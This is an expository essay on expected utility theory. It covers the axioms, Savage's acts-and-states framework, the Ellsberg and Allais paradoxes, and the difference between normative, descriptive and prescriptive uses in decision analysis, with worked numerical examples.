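# The normative and descriptive roles of expected utility theory

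## What expected utility theory says

Expected utility theory is a theory of choice for situations where a person is uncertain what their actions will lead to, such as buying a lottery ticket or agreeing to an operation. It ranks options by a weighted average, calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

Economists and philosophers use expected utility theory both normatively, as a standard for what a rational decision maker ought to do, and descriptively, as a model of what actual decision makers do. Moscati calls these the theory's two faces in *The History and Methodology of Expected Utility* (2023). The theory was the dominant economic model of individual choice under uncertainty from the middle of the twentieth century until at least the 1990s, while philosophers since the 1950s have mostly treated it as a standard. Because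 both uses share one formula, it is easy to mistake an argument for one use for an argument for the other. Distinguishing them requires knowing the formula and the assumptions behind it.

### Outcomes, lotteries and utility

An outcome is anything that might happen to a person and matter to them, such as a sum of money, a holiday or an illness. A lottery is an option that gives each of several outcomes with a stated probability, where the probabilities add up to 1. A sure thing counts as a lottery too, with probability 1 on a single outcome. A utility function *u* assigns a number to every outcome. If *p* is a lottery and *p(x)* is the probability it gives to outcome *x*, the expected utility of *p* is

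EU(p) = Σ p(x)u(x)

with the sum running over all the outcomes. An expected utility maximizer prefers lottery *p* to lottery *q* exactly when EU(p) is greater than EU(q).

Suppose that someone's utility for money is its square root, and that they can have either 3,000 dollars for certain or an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing. The certain 3,000 dollars has a utility of √3,000, about 54.8. The gamble has an expected utility of ½ × √10,000 + ½ × √0, which is 50. So they take the 3,000 dollars, even though the gamble's average payoff is 5,000 dollars. The gamble's "certainty equivalent", the certain sum they would find exactly as good, is 2,500 dollars, since √2,500 = 50. Someone whose utility equalled the amount of money would take the gamble. Both choices are consistent with the theory, which represents caution about money only by the shape of *u*.

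In 1728 the Swiss mathematician Gabriel Cramer considered a coin game that pays 1 écu if the first tails comes on the first throw, 2 if it comes on the second, 4 if it comes on the third, and so on. The average payoff is ½ + ½ + ½ + …, which is infinite, yet nobody of good sense would pay much to play. Moscati recounts that Cramer proposed that people value money by the use they can make of it, and that the square root of the amount might capture this value. The game's expected utility is then about 1.71, which makes the game worth about 1.71², or 2.9 écus.

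Utility can measure preferences for things other than money. *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) gives the example of a person choosing a holiday who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. We can measure how much better they think Bangkok is than Amsterdam by offering them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjusting the odds until they find it exactly as good as Bangkok. If that happens at a ¾ chance of Cardiff, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on the utility scale. Bangkok therefore gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5. Both scales are equally good, as Celsius and Fahrenheit are, because only the relative sizes of the gaps carry information. For the same reason, we cannot use the numbers to compare how much two people enjoy Cardiff.

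### The axioms

All this assumes that people weigh lotteries by expected utility, but doesn't explain why they should or why we should think they do. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern reframed the question by starting from preferences between lotteries and asking which preferences a utility function could represent. Their answer was a few conditions, or axioms. In the notation used here, *p ≽ q* means that the person finds *p* at least as good as *q*, *p ≻ q* means strict preference, and *p ~ q* means indifference. The mixture αp + (1−α)r gives lottery *p* with probability α and lottery *r* otherwise.

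- Completeness: for any *p* and *q*, either *p ≽ q* or *q ≽ p* (or both). The person can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if *p ≽ q* and *q ≽ r*, then *p ≽ r*.
- Continuity: if *p ≽ q ≽ r*, there is some α between 0 and 1 for which αp + (1−α)r ~ q. Some mixture of the better and the worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any *r* and any α strictly between 0 and 1, *p ≽ q* if and only if αp + (1−α)r ≽ αq + (1−α)r. Mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred.

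People have questioned every one of these axioms. Completeness seems harmless when the options are investment portfolios, but much less so when they are, say, two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. The usual defense of transitivity is the money pump argument. Someone who prefers B to A, C to B and A to C will swap A for B, then B for C, then pay a little to swap C for A, ending up with A again but less money. Some people object to continuity because they would not risk their life for 10 dollars at any odds. The reply is that they would cross a street to pick up a 10-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

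Independence is the axiom the theory relies on most, and most of the later argument was about it. Thoma's *Decision Theory* illustrates it with a game that may not take place tonight. If I would rather play for a 10% chance of a pitcher of beer than for a 20% chance of a pint, a change in the probability that the game takes place should not change that preference, because the possibility of no game is common to both options.

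Expected utility theory also assumes that a lottery whose prizes are themselves lottery tickets is the same option as the single-stage lottery with the same overall odds. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, points out that this assumption is an unstated part of the mathematics, and that real agents may be unable or unwilling to treat the two as the same. Mongin also notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's 1947 appendix had no separate independence axiom. Later writers made it explicit and prominent.

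### What the theorem proves

The result is a representation theorem, a proof that preferences satisfying certain axioms can be described as maximizing something. It runs in both directions. A person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

p ≽ q exactly when EU(p) ≥ EU(q),

and *u* is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

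The main idea of the proof is the same as in the holiday example. By continuity, each outcome *x* is exactly as good as some lottery between the best and worst outcomes, and the chance of the best outcome in that lottery can serve as u(x). If we replace each outcome of any lottery with its matching lottery between best and worst, the result is as good as the original, by independence. Multiplying out the stages leaves a simple lottery that gives the best outcome with probability Σ p(x)u(x) and the worst otherwise. Independence also implies that, of two such lotteries, the person prefers the one with the greater chance of the best outcome. They therefore rank all lotteries by Σ p(x)u(x), which is expected utility.

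In the money example, with 0 as the worst outcome and 10,000 as the best, the utility of 3,000 becomes 0.548, which means the person finds 3,000 exactly as good as a 54.8% chance of 10,000. The gamble offers only a 50% chance, so they turn it down.

The theorem shows only that if preferences satisfy the axioms, a utility function represents them. It does not show that anyone has or should have such preferences, that a person who has them calculates anything, or that the numbers measure how strongly the person wants things. Some theorists hold that utility only summarizes preferences or choices, and others that it is a real strength of desire. The mathematics is compatible with both views. Thoma adds that a person who can be represented as maximizing expected utility may also fit some quite different representation, so it takes a further argument to show that the expected utility version is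 the true account of their mind.

### Savage's version: acts and states

The probabilities in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries are given, unlike those in most decisions. Savage, an American statistician, therefore started without probabilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972; first published in 1954). He used states of the world (full descriptions of whatever the person is unsure about), consequences, and acts, which are rules that assign a consequence to each state.

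Savage's example is an omelet. Five good eggs are already in the bowl, and the sixth, still unbroken, may be rotten. The consequences below are his, but the utilities in brackets are made up for illustration.

| Act | Egg is good | Egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelet (10) | no omelet, five good eggs destroyed (0) |
| Break it into a saucer | six-egg omelet, saucer to wash (9) | five-egg omelet, saucer to wash (7) |
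| Throw it away | five-egg omelet, one good egg destroyed (6) | five-egg omelet (8) |

Nobody has told the cook how likely the egg is to be good. If the cook's own degree of belief that it is good is π, using the bowl has an expected utility of 10π and using the saucer has 7 + 2π. The bowl has the higher expected utility only when π is above 7/8. So an expected utility maximizer with these tastes who cracks the egg straight into the bowl must be at least 7/8 confident that it is good.

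Savage made that backward step general. He laid down postulates on preferences among acts and proved that anyone who satisfies them behaves as the formula

U(f) = Σ P(s)u(f(s))

requires, where f(s) is the consequence of act *f* in state *s*. The preferences fix the utility function *u*, up to zero and unit as before, and a single probability function *P*, which theorists usually read as the person's beliefs. The price is a very large set of preferences. The person has to rank every possible assignment of consequences to states, including an act that results in a miserable wet stroll when it does not rain.

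### The sure-thing principle and independence

One of Savage's ideas closely resembles independence. In his example, a businessman considering a property believes that the outcome of the next presidential election affects whether it is a good purchase. He decides that he would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy without knowing who will win. Savage called this the sure-thing principle and left it informal. *The Sure-Thing Principle* (Baccelli and Hartmann, 2023) shows that it underlay two of his postulates, P2 and P3, but nearly all decision theorists now use the name for P2 alone.

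P2 concerns acts that partly coincide. Write fEh for the act that gives what *f* gives if event E happens and what *h* gives if it does not. Then for any acts *f*, *g*, *h* and *h′*,

fEh ≽ gEh if and only if fEh′ ≽ gEh′.

If two acts give the same result in some states, those states should not affect the choice between them, whatever the shared result is. Independence rests on the same idea, with the probability α in place of the event E and the shared lottery *r* in place of the shared act *h*. But the two conditions are, in Mongin's words, "by no means mathematically equivalent", and decision theorists took a long time to separate them.

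The most obvious difference is that P2 does not mention probabilities. A case Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961 shows why this matters. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The table shows what four bets pay, in dollars.

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| black | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| red or yellow | 100 | 0 | 100 |
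| black or yellow | 0 | 100 | 100 |

Thoma reports that most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. In each choice, a yellow ball pays the same whichever bet someone takes. Under the sure-thing principle, yellow should therefore not affect the preference, and anyone who prefers red to black should also prefer red or yellow to black or yellow. The common preferences violate this principle but not independence as an axiom about lotteries, because nobody has stated a probability for black and there are no lotteries to mix.

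The sure-thing principle and independence also differ when everyone agrees on the probabilities. If a coin is fair, a bet that pays 100 dollars on heads and one that pays 100 dollars on tails are the same lottery. In Savage's framework they are different acts, and the sure-thing principle (P2) on its own does not require anyone to be indifferent between them. Deriving independence from it takes further assumptions, including that preferences between acts depend only on the outcomes and their probabilities.

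### One theorem, two sentences

The representation theorem can support a claim about how a rational person would choose or a claim about how people actually choose, but each requires an extra premise. The first requires that a rational person's preferences satisfy the axioms, and the second that people's actual preferences do. The mathematics is the same in both cases and doesn't establish whether either premise is true. *Economic Theories and Their Dueling Interpretations* (Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues, 2022) compares an economic model to an architect's model of a town square, which may show a square that exists or one the architect would like to build, and a viewer can't tell which from the model alone.

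Savage wrote that his postulates could be read either as a prediction about the behavior of "people, or animals", or as a criterion of consistency resembling logic, and that he was interested in them as a criterion. He thought they were crude as a prediction, though useful within limits.

Observed choices can refute the claim that people maximize expected utility. If most people keep betting the way Ellsberg described, no combination of utility function and beliefs will fit their choices. But the observer has to decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same. If getting 0 dollars after passing up a safer bet is a different outcome from getting 0 dollars otherwise, the violation may disappear, and with enough such redescription no choice would ever count as a violation.

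The same observations do not by themselves refute the claim that a rational person would choose so, since people also make mistakes in arithmetic and nobody concludes that arithmetic is wrong. A case in which someone understands the choice, makes no slip, and still has good reason to break an axiom would count against it. Arguments over such cases differ from arguments about how people actually choose, as Savage's defense of transitivity shows. He did not see how he could refute a person who said that the postulates simply went against their taste. He could only report that when he noticed a cycle in his own preferences, he felt uncomfortable, much as he did on finding that his beliefs contradicted each other, and that he then had no trouble reversing one of those preferences.

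Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that Savage's case for expected utility as a norm relies on assumptions that experiments have refuted. If he is right, evidence about how people choose can weaken the normative claim by undermining an argument for it.

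## Normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories of decision

Expected utility theory is used to set a standard for choices and to predict them. Advisers also use it to help people decide, for example, whether to have an operation. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky treated this "prescriptive" use as a separate role with its own test of success.

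### Three roles and three tests

A normative theory concerns how an ideally rational person, who never gets anxious or tired and never miscalculates, would choose. We test it by argument, and it fails if there is good reason, on reflection, to choose differently.

A descriptive theory concerns how people actually choose, and why. It succeeds if it fits and predicts their choices, and fails otherwise, even if the choices it predicted would have been sensible.

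A prescriptive theory concerns how to help real people make better choices, given their limited time, attention and ability to calculate. It succeeds if those who use it make better decisions than they would have without it. A logically perfect method fails this test if nobody can answer the questions it involves.

Bell and colleagues use stochastic dominance to show the difference between normative, descriptive and prescriptive theories. One lottery dominates another if, for every sum, it gives at least as good a chance of winning at least that much, and for some sum a better chance. For example, a 30% chance of 100 dollars dominates a 20% chance of 100 dollars. People sometimes choose a dominated option. A normative theory that allowed such choices would be unsatisfactory, while a descriptive theory has to account for them. The task for a prescriptive theory is the practical one of finding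 a procedure that makes them rarer.

The prescriptive test depends on a normative one, because judging whether decisions are better requires a standard. Baron (2012), in *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making*, assigns norms to philosophy, descriptions to psychology and prescriptions to something like engineering. He holds that the standard must be justified independently of what people do. If researchers assumed that people are rational and inferred the norm from their choices, they would conclude that people are rational and that nobody needs help.

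### Why two categories were too few

Decision analysis, the practice of using decision theory to advise people, dates from the 1960s. Brown (1989), in *Toward a Prescriptive Science and Technology of Decision Aiding*, recalls that people in the field widely assumed that a sound normative theory would lead directly to useful procedures. Schlaifer at Harvard and Howard at Stanford developed such procedures, but the procedures proved hard to apply. This drew attention to the people who had to use them, and a strong tradition of behavioral research began in the 1970s. By the 1980s some practitioners were doing research that was neither normative nor descriptive. According to Baron, the threefold distinction emerged independently in works by Freeling in 1984, Baron himself in 1985, and Bell, Raiffa and Tversky in 1988, although parts of it were already implicit in John Stuart Mill and Herbert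 Simon.

Bell and colleagues describe a medical study that shows what the two older categories, normative and descriptive, leave out. McNeil and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine that they had lung cancer and to choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 90 survive the treatment, 70 are alive after a year and 38 after five years. Of 100 who have treatment B, all survive the treatment, 79 are alive after a year and 26 after five. Some participants read these survival figures, and others read the same facts as numbers of deaths. Among those who read about survival, 37% chose treatment B, compared with 61% of those who read about deaths.

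Under expected utility theory both groups faced the same choice, so the wording should have made no difference. A descriptive theory can try to explain why it did. But a doctor has to choose some wording, and neither normative nor descriptive theory helps with that choice. An obvious remedy is to give both sets of figures. When the researchers tried this, the answers were much closer to those of people who had read only about deaths. Most participants who saw that their answers were inconsistent wanted to change one but were not sure which. Such findings matter a great deal for giving advice, though they have little bearing on what ideal rationality requires.

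### How decision analysis works

Savage's theorem starts from a person who can already rank every act, and derives that person's probabilities and utilities from the ranking. Bell and colleagues explain that the prescriptive use reverses this order. The client wants help because they can't rank the acts, so the analyst starts with a few simple comparisons the client can make, builds probabilities and utilities from them, and uses those to rank the acts.

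The analyst first structures the decision by identifying the options, what each could lead to, and what the client is uncertain about. Brown suspects that analysts' most serious technical failures happen at this stage, because the same decision can be described as broadly as going west or as narrowly as taking a bus to the airport. The client may also have overlooked a better option, although listing the known ones carefully can bring others to mind.

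Next the analyst elicits probabilities, for instance by asking whether a quantity is more likely to fall inside a certain range or outside it. Most people, including experts, give ranges that are too narrow, but they improve with systematic feedback. The analyst also elicits utilities by asking about simple imaginary lotteries, as in the earlier holiday example.

The answers will usually conflict somewhere, so the analyst checks them against each other. Transitivity helps with this. Suppose a client can't choose between two very different options, A and C. The analyst invents an option B that the client finds clearly worse than A and clearly better than C, which suggests that the client prefers A to C. A careful analyst then looks for an option D that the client finds worse than C but better than A. If there is one, the first result is only weak evidence that the client prefers A.

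When answers conflict, the client thinks again and revises them. Bell and colleagues tend to treat incoherent probabilities as mistakes to correct, whereas incoherent utilities may mean that the analyst has left out something the client cares about. In one of their examples, a woman's earlier answers imply that she should prefer an even chance of 10,000 dollars or nothing to a certain 2,000 dollars. But she says she would take the 2,000 dollars, because she would feel terrible if she gambled and got nothing. The analyst can ask what she would pay to be rid of that feeling, and can remind her of the delight of winning. She may find that the regret matters less than she thought. If it still matters to her, the analyst should include it in the description of the outcome.

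When clients revise their answers, some get more confused the longer they reflect, and others produce consistent answers that don't match what they want. The analyst rarely needs exact numbers, though. If a client can't say whether some quantity is 10, 15 or 20, and the best option changes only at 40, the uncertainty doesn't affect which option is best.

The two cancer treatments show how an axiom can be useful in practice. The choice can be represented by an urn of 100 balls, each with one label for the outcome under treatment A and another for the outcome under treatment B. The labels can be arranged so that 78 balls have the same outcome on both. Those balls give no reason to prefer either treatment, so the analyst removes them.

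| Outcome | A | B | A′ | B′ | A″ | B″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dies during treatment | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Dies within the first year | 20 | 21 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dies between one and five years | 32 | 53 | 0 | 21 | 0 | 22 |
| Lives at least five years | 38 | 26 | 12 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Total balls | 100 | 100 | 22 | 22 | 22 | 22 |

Removing the outcomes that both treatments share leaves A′ and B′. A″ is a slightly worse version of A′, and B″ is a slightly better version of B′. The patient can think about whether she would give up the certainty of living between one and five years (B″) for an even chance of dying in treatment or living at least five (A″). If she would, she prefers A″ to B″. She should then also prefer A′ to B′, since A′ is better than A″ and B′ is worse than B″. If outcomes that both treatments share should not affect the choice, she should prefer A to B.

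That last step is the sure-thing principle, and the patient can question it. Bell and colleagues imagine her asking whether, if she picks A, anyone will tell her what would have happened under B. If so, the outcome on a ball whose two labels match might feel different to her, because she would know that the other treatment would have been no better. She and the analyst then have to decide whether that feeling should count.

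In 1988 there was little evidence that the method passed its own test. Bell and colleagues admit that they can't cite a trial in which people who learned the method did better than a control group. They mention some favorable laboratory data but don't expect it to convince skeptics. They also argue that it is hard to name a better alternative and that the method appeals to many people who have thought hard about the problem. But that appeal is mainly a reason to accept the method as a norm, and it doesn't show that clients end up better off.

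Such evidence is hard to get because, as Brown points out, we usually can't know what would have followed from a different decision, or what a different method would have recommended. He proposes judging a decision aid by its soundness, its cost and its acceptability to its users, with logical coherence as only one part of soundness. By this measure, a logically flawed method could be worth using if it improves on unaided intuition and clients will accept it. Brown thinks the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a popular technique that he and other theorists had looked down on, may be an example.

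### Using a descriptive theory to apply a norm

Eliciting utilities involves a hidden descriptive assumption. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001), in *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, point out that analysts traditionally use expected utility theory twice, first to infer utilities from people's answers and then to calculate the best decision. The first use works only if people maximize expected utility when they answer. If they don't, the utilities will be wrong, and the advice based on them may be too.

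Suppose a patient finds living in a certain health state exactly as good as a gamble with a 0.90 chance of full health and a 0.10 chance of death. If full health has a utility of 1 and death 0, expected utility theory gives

u(state) = 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0 = 0.90.

Analysts call this the probability equivalence method. They can also fix the gamble and ask which health state, for certain, would be equally good. For an expected utility maximizer, both methods give the same utilities, but Sugden (2022), in *Debiasing or regularisation?*, reports that they usually give different ones. People who match a health state to a gamble, and then match that gamble to a health state, tend to name a better state than the one they started with.

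Prospect theory, a descriptive theory by Kahneman and Tversky, offers two explanations: people don't weigh probabilities evenly, and losses affect them more than equal gains. One formula for the weight that people give to a probability *p* of a gain is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1−p)^γ)^(1/γ).

With γ = 0.61, a probability of 0.90 gets a weight of 0.938 / (0.938 + 0.245)^(1/0.61), which is about 0.71. The patient was treating a 90% chance of full health as if it were a 71% chance. On this account, the utility of the health state is

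u(state) = 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0 = 0.71.

This leaves out loss aversion. A patient who sees the certain health state as something they already have, and death as losing it, will demand a higher chance of success before accepting the gamble. Correcting for loss aversion can therefore lower the figure further.

Curing the condition is worth 0.10 per patient on this scale if the health state has a utility of 0.90, but 0.29, nearly three times as much, if the utility is 0.71. This difference could change which treatments a health service pays for and what advice an individual receives. Suppose an operation offers an 80% chance of full health and a 20% risk of death. Its expected utility is 0.80, so the patient should refuse it if the health state has a utility of 0.90 and accept it if the utility is 0.71. But accepting it would conflict with the patient's own statement that they would need a 90%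 chance of success.

Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction only when there is no time for an interview in which people can reconsider inconsistent answers. In their experiment, the correction removed the discrepancy between the two methods. *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement* (Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues, 2007) later compared five ways of measuring utilities. Prospect theory improved on expected utility theory when people compared a certain outcome with a gamble, as the patient above did, but not when they compared two gambles, so the case for correcting answers depends on which kind of comparison people were asked to make.

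Even where the correction works, it is unclear what the 0.71 measures. The agreement between the two methods is evidence about what caused their earlier disagreement, but it doesn't show that the patient's true utility was 0.71 all along. Sugden argues that expected utility theory contains no concept of a true preference. Many different sets of preferences satisfy the axioms, and the theory provides no way to tell which set is the true one for someone whose answers violate them. Bell and colleagues had already called it a "Platonic myth" that such utilities exist deep down for an analyst to uncover.

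Sugden therefore prefers to think of the correction as "regularisation". Public officials need consistent figures because they have to divide a health budget and justify the division. They can adjust people's answers to fit a standard that the officials accept, without claiming that anyone made a mistake. This is a good defense of using 0.71 to set priorities for a health service, but a much weaker defense of telling this particular patient to have the operation. It would be better to explain the discrepancy to the patient and ask what they want to do.

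### Norms that people cannot follow

Savage's theory requires a person to rank every possible act, which no human being can do. Many philosophers hold that "ought" implies "can", meaning that people are obliged to do only what they can do. If they are right, nobody is obliged to satisfy Savage's axioms in full, and one might conclude that the theory is not a norm for human beings.

The usual reply is that a norm can be a standard for evaluating choices without being an instruction, which is how Baron defines normative models. If I guess the population of a city, the standard is the true population, even though I have no way of knowing it. Nobody should blame me for missing it, but a closer guess is still better. On this view, "ought implies can" limits what we may advise people to do or blame them for, but not the standard for evaluating their choices.

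I think this reply is sound, but it means we can no longer conclude that a person should have chosen differently just because their choice falls short of a standard. It also removes one reason to expect people to meet the standard, because they can sincerely accept a principle they are unable to follow.

Rules of thumb raise a different problem. Suppose someone is looking for an apartment. With a full expected utility calculation, they would find one worth 100 on their utility scale. By taking the first apartment that meets a few requirements, which Herbert Simon called satisficing, they would find one worth 95 on average. If the time and worry of calculating lower their utility by 10, they end up with 90 and would do better with the rule. Baron warns that norms can be self-defeating in this way when people treat them as procedures. The case doesn't refute expected utility as a standard,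 since we judged the rule better by comparing expected utilities.

A theorist could include the time and effort of thinking in the utility function and show that satisficing maximizes expected utility. But Bell and colleagues note that such a function may be far too complicated to construct, in which case the practical advice should be to satisfice. Working out whether a calculation is worth the effort also takes calculation, so a limited agent has to stop calculating at some point without having worked out whether it should.

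The theory is harder to defend when a rule does better because the calculation uses bad information. Bell and colleagues suggest that people may have learned from experience that unlikely events happen more often than they are supposed to, and that deals with a possible loss turn out worse than an objective analysis would predict. Someone who calculates carefully with the stated odds could then do worse than someone who distrusts them. A defender of the theory can say that the calculation should have used better probabilities. This defends the theory as a norm, but the method still fails the prescriptive test for a client who has no better probabilities. If researchers don't know the right probabilities either, they can't use the theory to show that the rule is better, and can only compare how people do over many decisions.

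People who cannot apply a norm in full can still find a shortened form of it useful. Baron gives the example of a decision that affects many people, where simply asking which option has the best overall outcome can be quicker than weighing several moral principles against each other.

### What makes a theory normative?

Małecka (2019), in *The normative decision theory in economics*, doubts that expected utility theory is normative in the sense economists usually intend. She finds that economists and philosophers of economics use the word "normative" in several ways. Some regard the axioms as an ideal, or as formal conditions that preferences ought to satisfy. Others describe the theory as a model of an idealized decision maker, or as a standard for evaluating actions. She argues that these uses amount to two claims, that the theory defines rationality and that people can use it as a guide.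 In her view, neither claim shows how people ought to behave.

A definition of rationality doesn't establish that anyone should be rational in that sense. Expected utility theory can guide someone who wants to choose rationally, but a theory of altruistic behavior could equally guide someone who wants to be altruistic, and nobody calls that a normative theory. Małecka gives the same answer to the money pump argument, which she thinks shows only that consistent preferences can benefit the person who has them.

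One could object that altruism is a goal some people lack, while a money pump is bad for almost anyone, whatever they want. This would give expected utility theory an unusually wide use as a guide. But the "ought" would still come from what people want and how likely they are to meet such a series of trades, rather than from the theory, so Małecka seems to be right on this point.

Vareman (2008), in *Norms and descriptions*, similarly finds no feature of subjective expected utility theories that makes them normative or descriptive, and holds that people can use them in either way. The three roles can still be distinguished, because the tests above can apply to uses of a theory instead of to the theory itself. But giving a theory one of these labels doesn't show that it passes the corresponding test. Małecka mentions a suggestion by the historian Wade Hands that economists may have started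 calling expected utility theory normative to defend it after experiments produced evidence against it. If they did, they still needed an argument that people should follow the theory.

Other writers have questioned the number of categories. *A re-examination of the normative-descriptive distinction in decision analysis* (1989) divides normative principles into broad imperatives such as "consider alternatives", formal axioms such as transitivity, and prescriptive guidelines. *From decision theory to decision aiding methodology* adds a fourth, "constructive" approach to the usual three. Bell and colleagues themselves call the line between normative and descriptive analysis very fuzzy, since researchers often adjust a norm to fit behavior better, or a description to make it look more rational. The scheme still seems useful, because its purpose is to separate the tests a model can pass or fail,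 and even a borderline model can pass one and fail another.

A more serious complaint is that norms distort research. Małecka draws on the psychologists Shira Elqayam and Jonathan Evans, who point out that the same answers to a well-known reasoning puzzle are mistakes under classical logic but can be rational under probability theory. Psychology has no method for deciding which norm applies. Małecka adds that researchers who take expected utility as their baseline tend to explain only the departures from it, although the same mental process may produce both the departures and the choices that conform to it.

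Baron thinks that a field that hopes to improve decisions needs a standard, because otherwise it will try to correct problems that don't exist. His example is some programs that taught people to "think outside the box", although the evidence was that most people had no difficulty doing so. The two positions are compatible, because an adviser needs norms but a psychologist who wants to know how people choose can leave them aside.

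The philosopher Francesco Guala has argued that decision theorists did test expected utility theory as a norm, by comparing it with an informal idea of rationality from the French economist Maurice Allais. On this idea, a rational person has consistent aims, uses suitable means and doesn't choose dominated options. Małecka objects to Guala's calling this "normative falsification", since falsifying a theory means confronting it with data, and here theorists only compared it with a notion they already accepted. She may be right about the word, but the comparison can still count against a norm by showing that an axiom, in this case independence, requires more than rationality does.

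## Allais's challenge to the theory as a standard of correct choice

Allais's best-known argument against independence uses a pair of choices between gambles. Allais (1953), in *Le Comportement de l'Homme Rationnel devant le Risque* ("The Behavior of Rational Man in the Face of Risk"), stated the prizes in millions of francs. Savage's version, given below, has the same probabilities but prizes in dollars.

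| | 2,500,000 dollars | 500,000 dollars | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gamble 2 | 0.10 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Gamble 3 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| Gamble 4 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.90 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 because it makes them rich for certain, and they don't want even a 1% risk of getting nothing. But when the same people choose between Gambles 3 and 4, they prefer Gamble 4. Both of these gambles will probably pay nothing, and a 10% chance of winning feels much like an 11% chance, so they choose the one with the bigger prize. This combination of preferences is the Allais pattern.

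No expected utility maximizer can have these preferences. The zero of the utility scale is arbitrary, so let u(0) = 0, and let *r* be the utility of 2,500,000 dollars divided by the utility of 500,000 dollars. If the utility of 500,000 dollars is 1, the expected utilities of the four gambles are

- Gamble 1: 1
- Gamble 2: 0.89 + 0.10r
- Gamble 3: 0.11
- Gamble 4: 0.10r

Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.10r, so *r* must be below 1.1. Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 requires 0.10r > 0.11, so *r* must be above 1.1. Therefore, no utility function gives Gambles 1 and 4. Someone whose utility is the square root of money has an *r* of √5, about 2.24, and should choose Gambles 2 and 4. Someone so cautious that they value the larger prize barely more than the smaller one should choose Gambles 1 and 3.

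The role of independence can be shown with a ticket that gives a 10/11 chance of 2,500,000 dollars and a 1/11 chance of nothing. Since only overall odds matter in the theory, Gamble 2 is the same as an 11% chance of this ticket and an 89% chance of 500,000 dollars. Gamble 1 is an 11% chance of 500,000 dollars and an 89% chance of 500,000 dollars. Gambles 3 and 4 are the same as Gambles 1 and 2, except that the shared 89% chance pays nothing. Under independence, the shared part makes no difference, so both choices depend only on whether the person prefers 500,000 dollars or the ticket.

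### What Allais was arguing

Since the late 1970s, most economists have treated the Allais pattern as evidence about behavior, to be explained by, for example, the uneven way in which people weigh probabilities. Mongin argues that Allais had a different purpose, and reconstructs his 1953 argument in four steps:

1. Expected utility theory is false of the "real man", and everyone agrees about this, including the theory's American defenders.
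2. The open question is whether the "rational man" would follow it. Deriving the theory from axioms doesn't answer this question, because we can ask the same thing about the axioms.
3. An abstract definition of rationality does not entail the theory.
4. Observing how rational people choose does not support the theory either.

Under Allais's abstract definition, a rational person can rank their options, uses objective probabilities where they exist, and never prefers a dominated lottery. The Allais pattern meets all three conditions. Neither Gamble 1 nor Gamble 2 dominates the other, because Gamble 2 gives a better chance of winning 2,500,000 dollars but a worse chance of winning at least 500,000. The same is true of Gambles 3 and 4.

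Under expected utility theory, only the average utility of a choice's possible outcomes matters. Allais thought that a rational person could also care how widely the utilities spread around that average. Jallais, Pradier and Teira explain in *Facts, Norms and Expected Utility Functions* that, for Allais, a cautious person may accept a lower average for a smaller spread, and someone who enjoys risk may do the opposite. Allais saw no grounds for calling either person irrational, though we might call the second imprudent.

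A defender of the theory could reply that Allais had left independence out of his definition. Mongin suspects that Allais expected this reply and added the fourth step to meet it. Allais proposed to observe people "whom one has reason in other respects to believe act rationally". The words "in other respects" matter because the grounds for calling these people rational must have nothing to do with how they choose between gambles, as Guala (1999) points out in *Economics and the Laboratory*. If the grounds did depend on those choices, the test would be circular.

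This way of arguing was much older than Allais. Jallais and colleagues trace it to Daniel Bernoulli, who supported his version of expected utility in 1738 by noting that it agreed with how merchants insured goods at sea. In the 1780s the Marquis de Condorcet objected that sensible merchants instead invest only when they are nearly certain of not losing everything and fairly likely to get their money back with a profit. Both men assumed that the way successful people handle risk shows how everyone else should handle it.

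Jallais and colleagues acknowledge two objections to that assumption. People have to agree on who the wise are before they can observe them, and this is already a normative question. The assumption also requires that the wise succeed because of their rule and not by luck.

In 1952 Allais sent a questionnaire to selected correspondents and gave a shorter one to members of his Paris seminar. The respondents were mostly well trained in probability. He analyzed about 100 sets of answers but published the results only in 1979. According to Mongin, 46% of the answers to the two choices violated expected utility theory. The other 54% gave answers that the theory allows, so even if everyone in the sample was rational, the survey suggests at most that rational people differ. It also recorded only first answers, which trained people can later take back, as Savage did.

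### May a rational person violate the theory, or must they?

Mongin separates two conclusions that Allais could have drawn. The weak one is that a rational person may violate expected utility theory, and the strong one is that rationality sometimes requires violating it. Allais was tempted by the strong conclusion, and wrote that for a very prudent person some implications of independence could be "entirely irrational".

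Allais gave two reasons for the paradoxical choices. One is that a prudent person may value certainty for its own sake, and the other is that chances can complement each other. In Gamble 1, an 11% chance of 500,000 dollars makes the prize certain, because the other 89% pays the same amount, whereas in Gamble 3 the same 11% is the person's only chance of winning anything.

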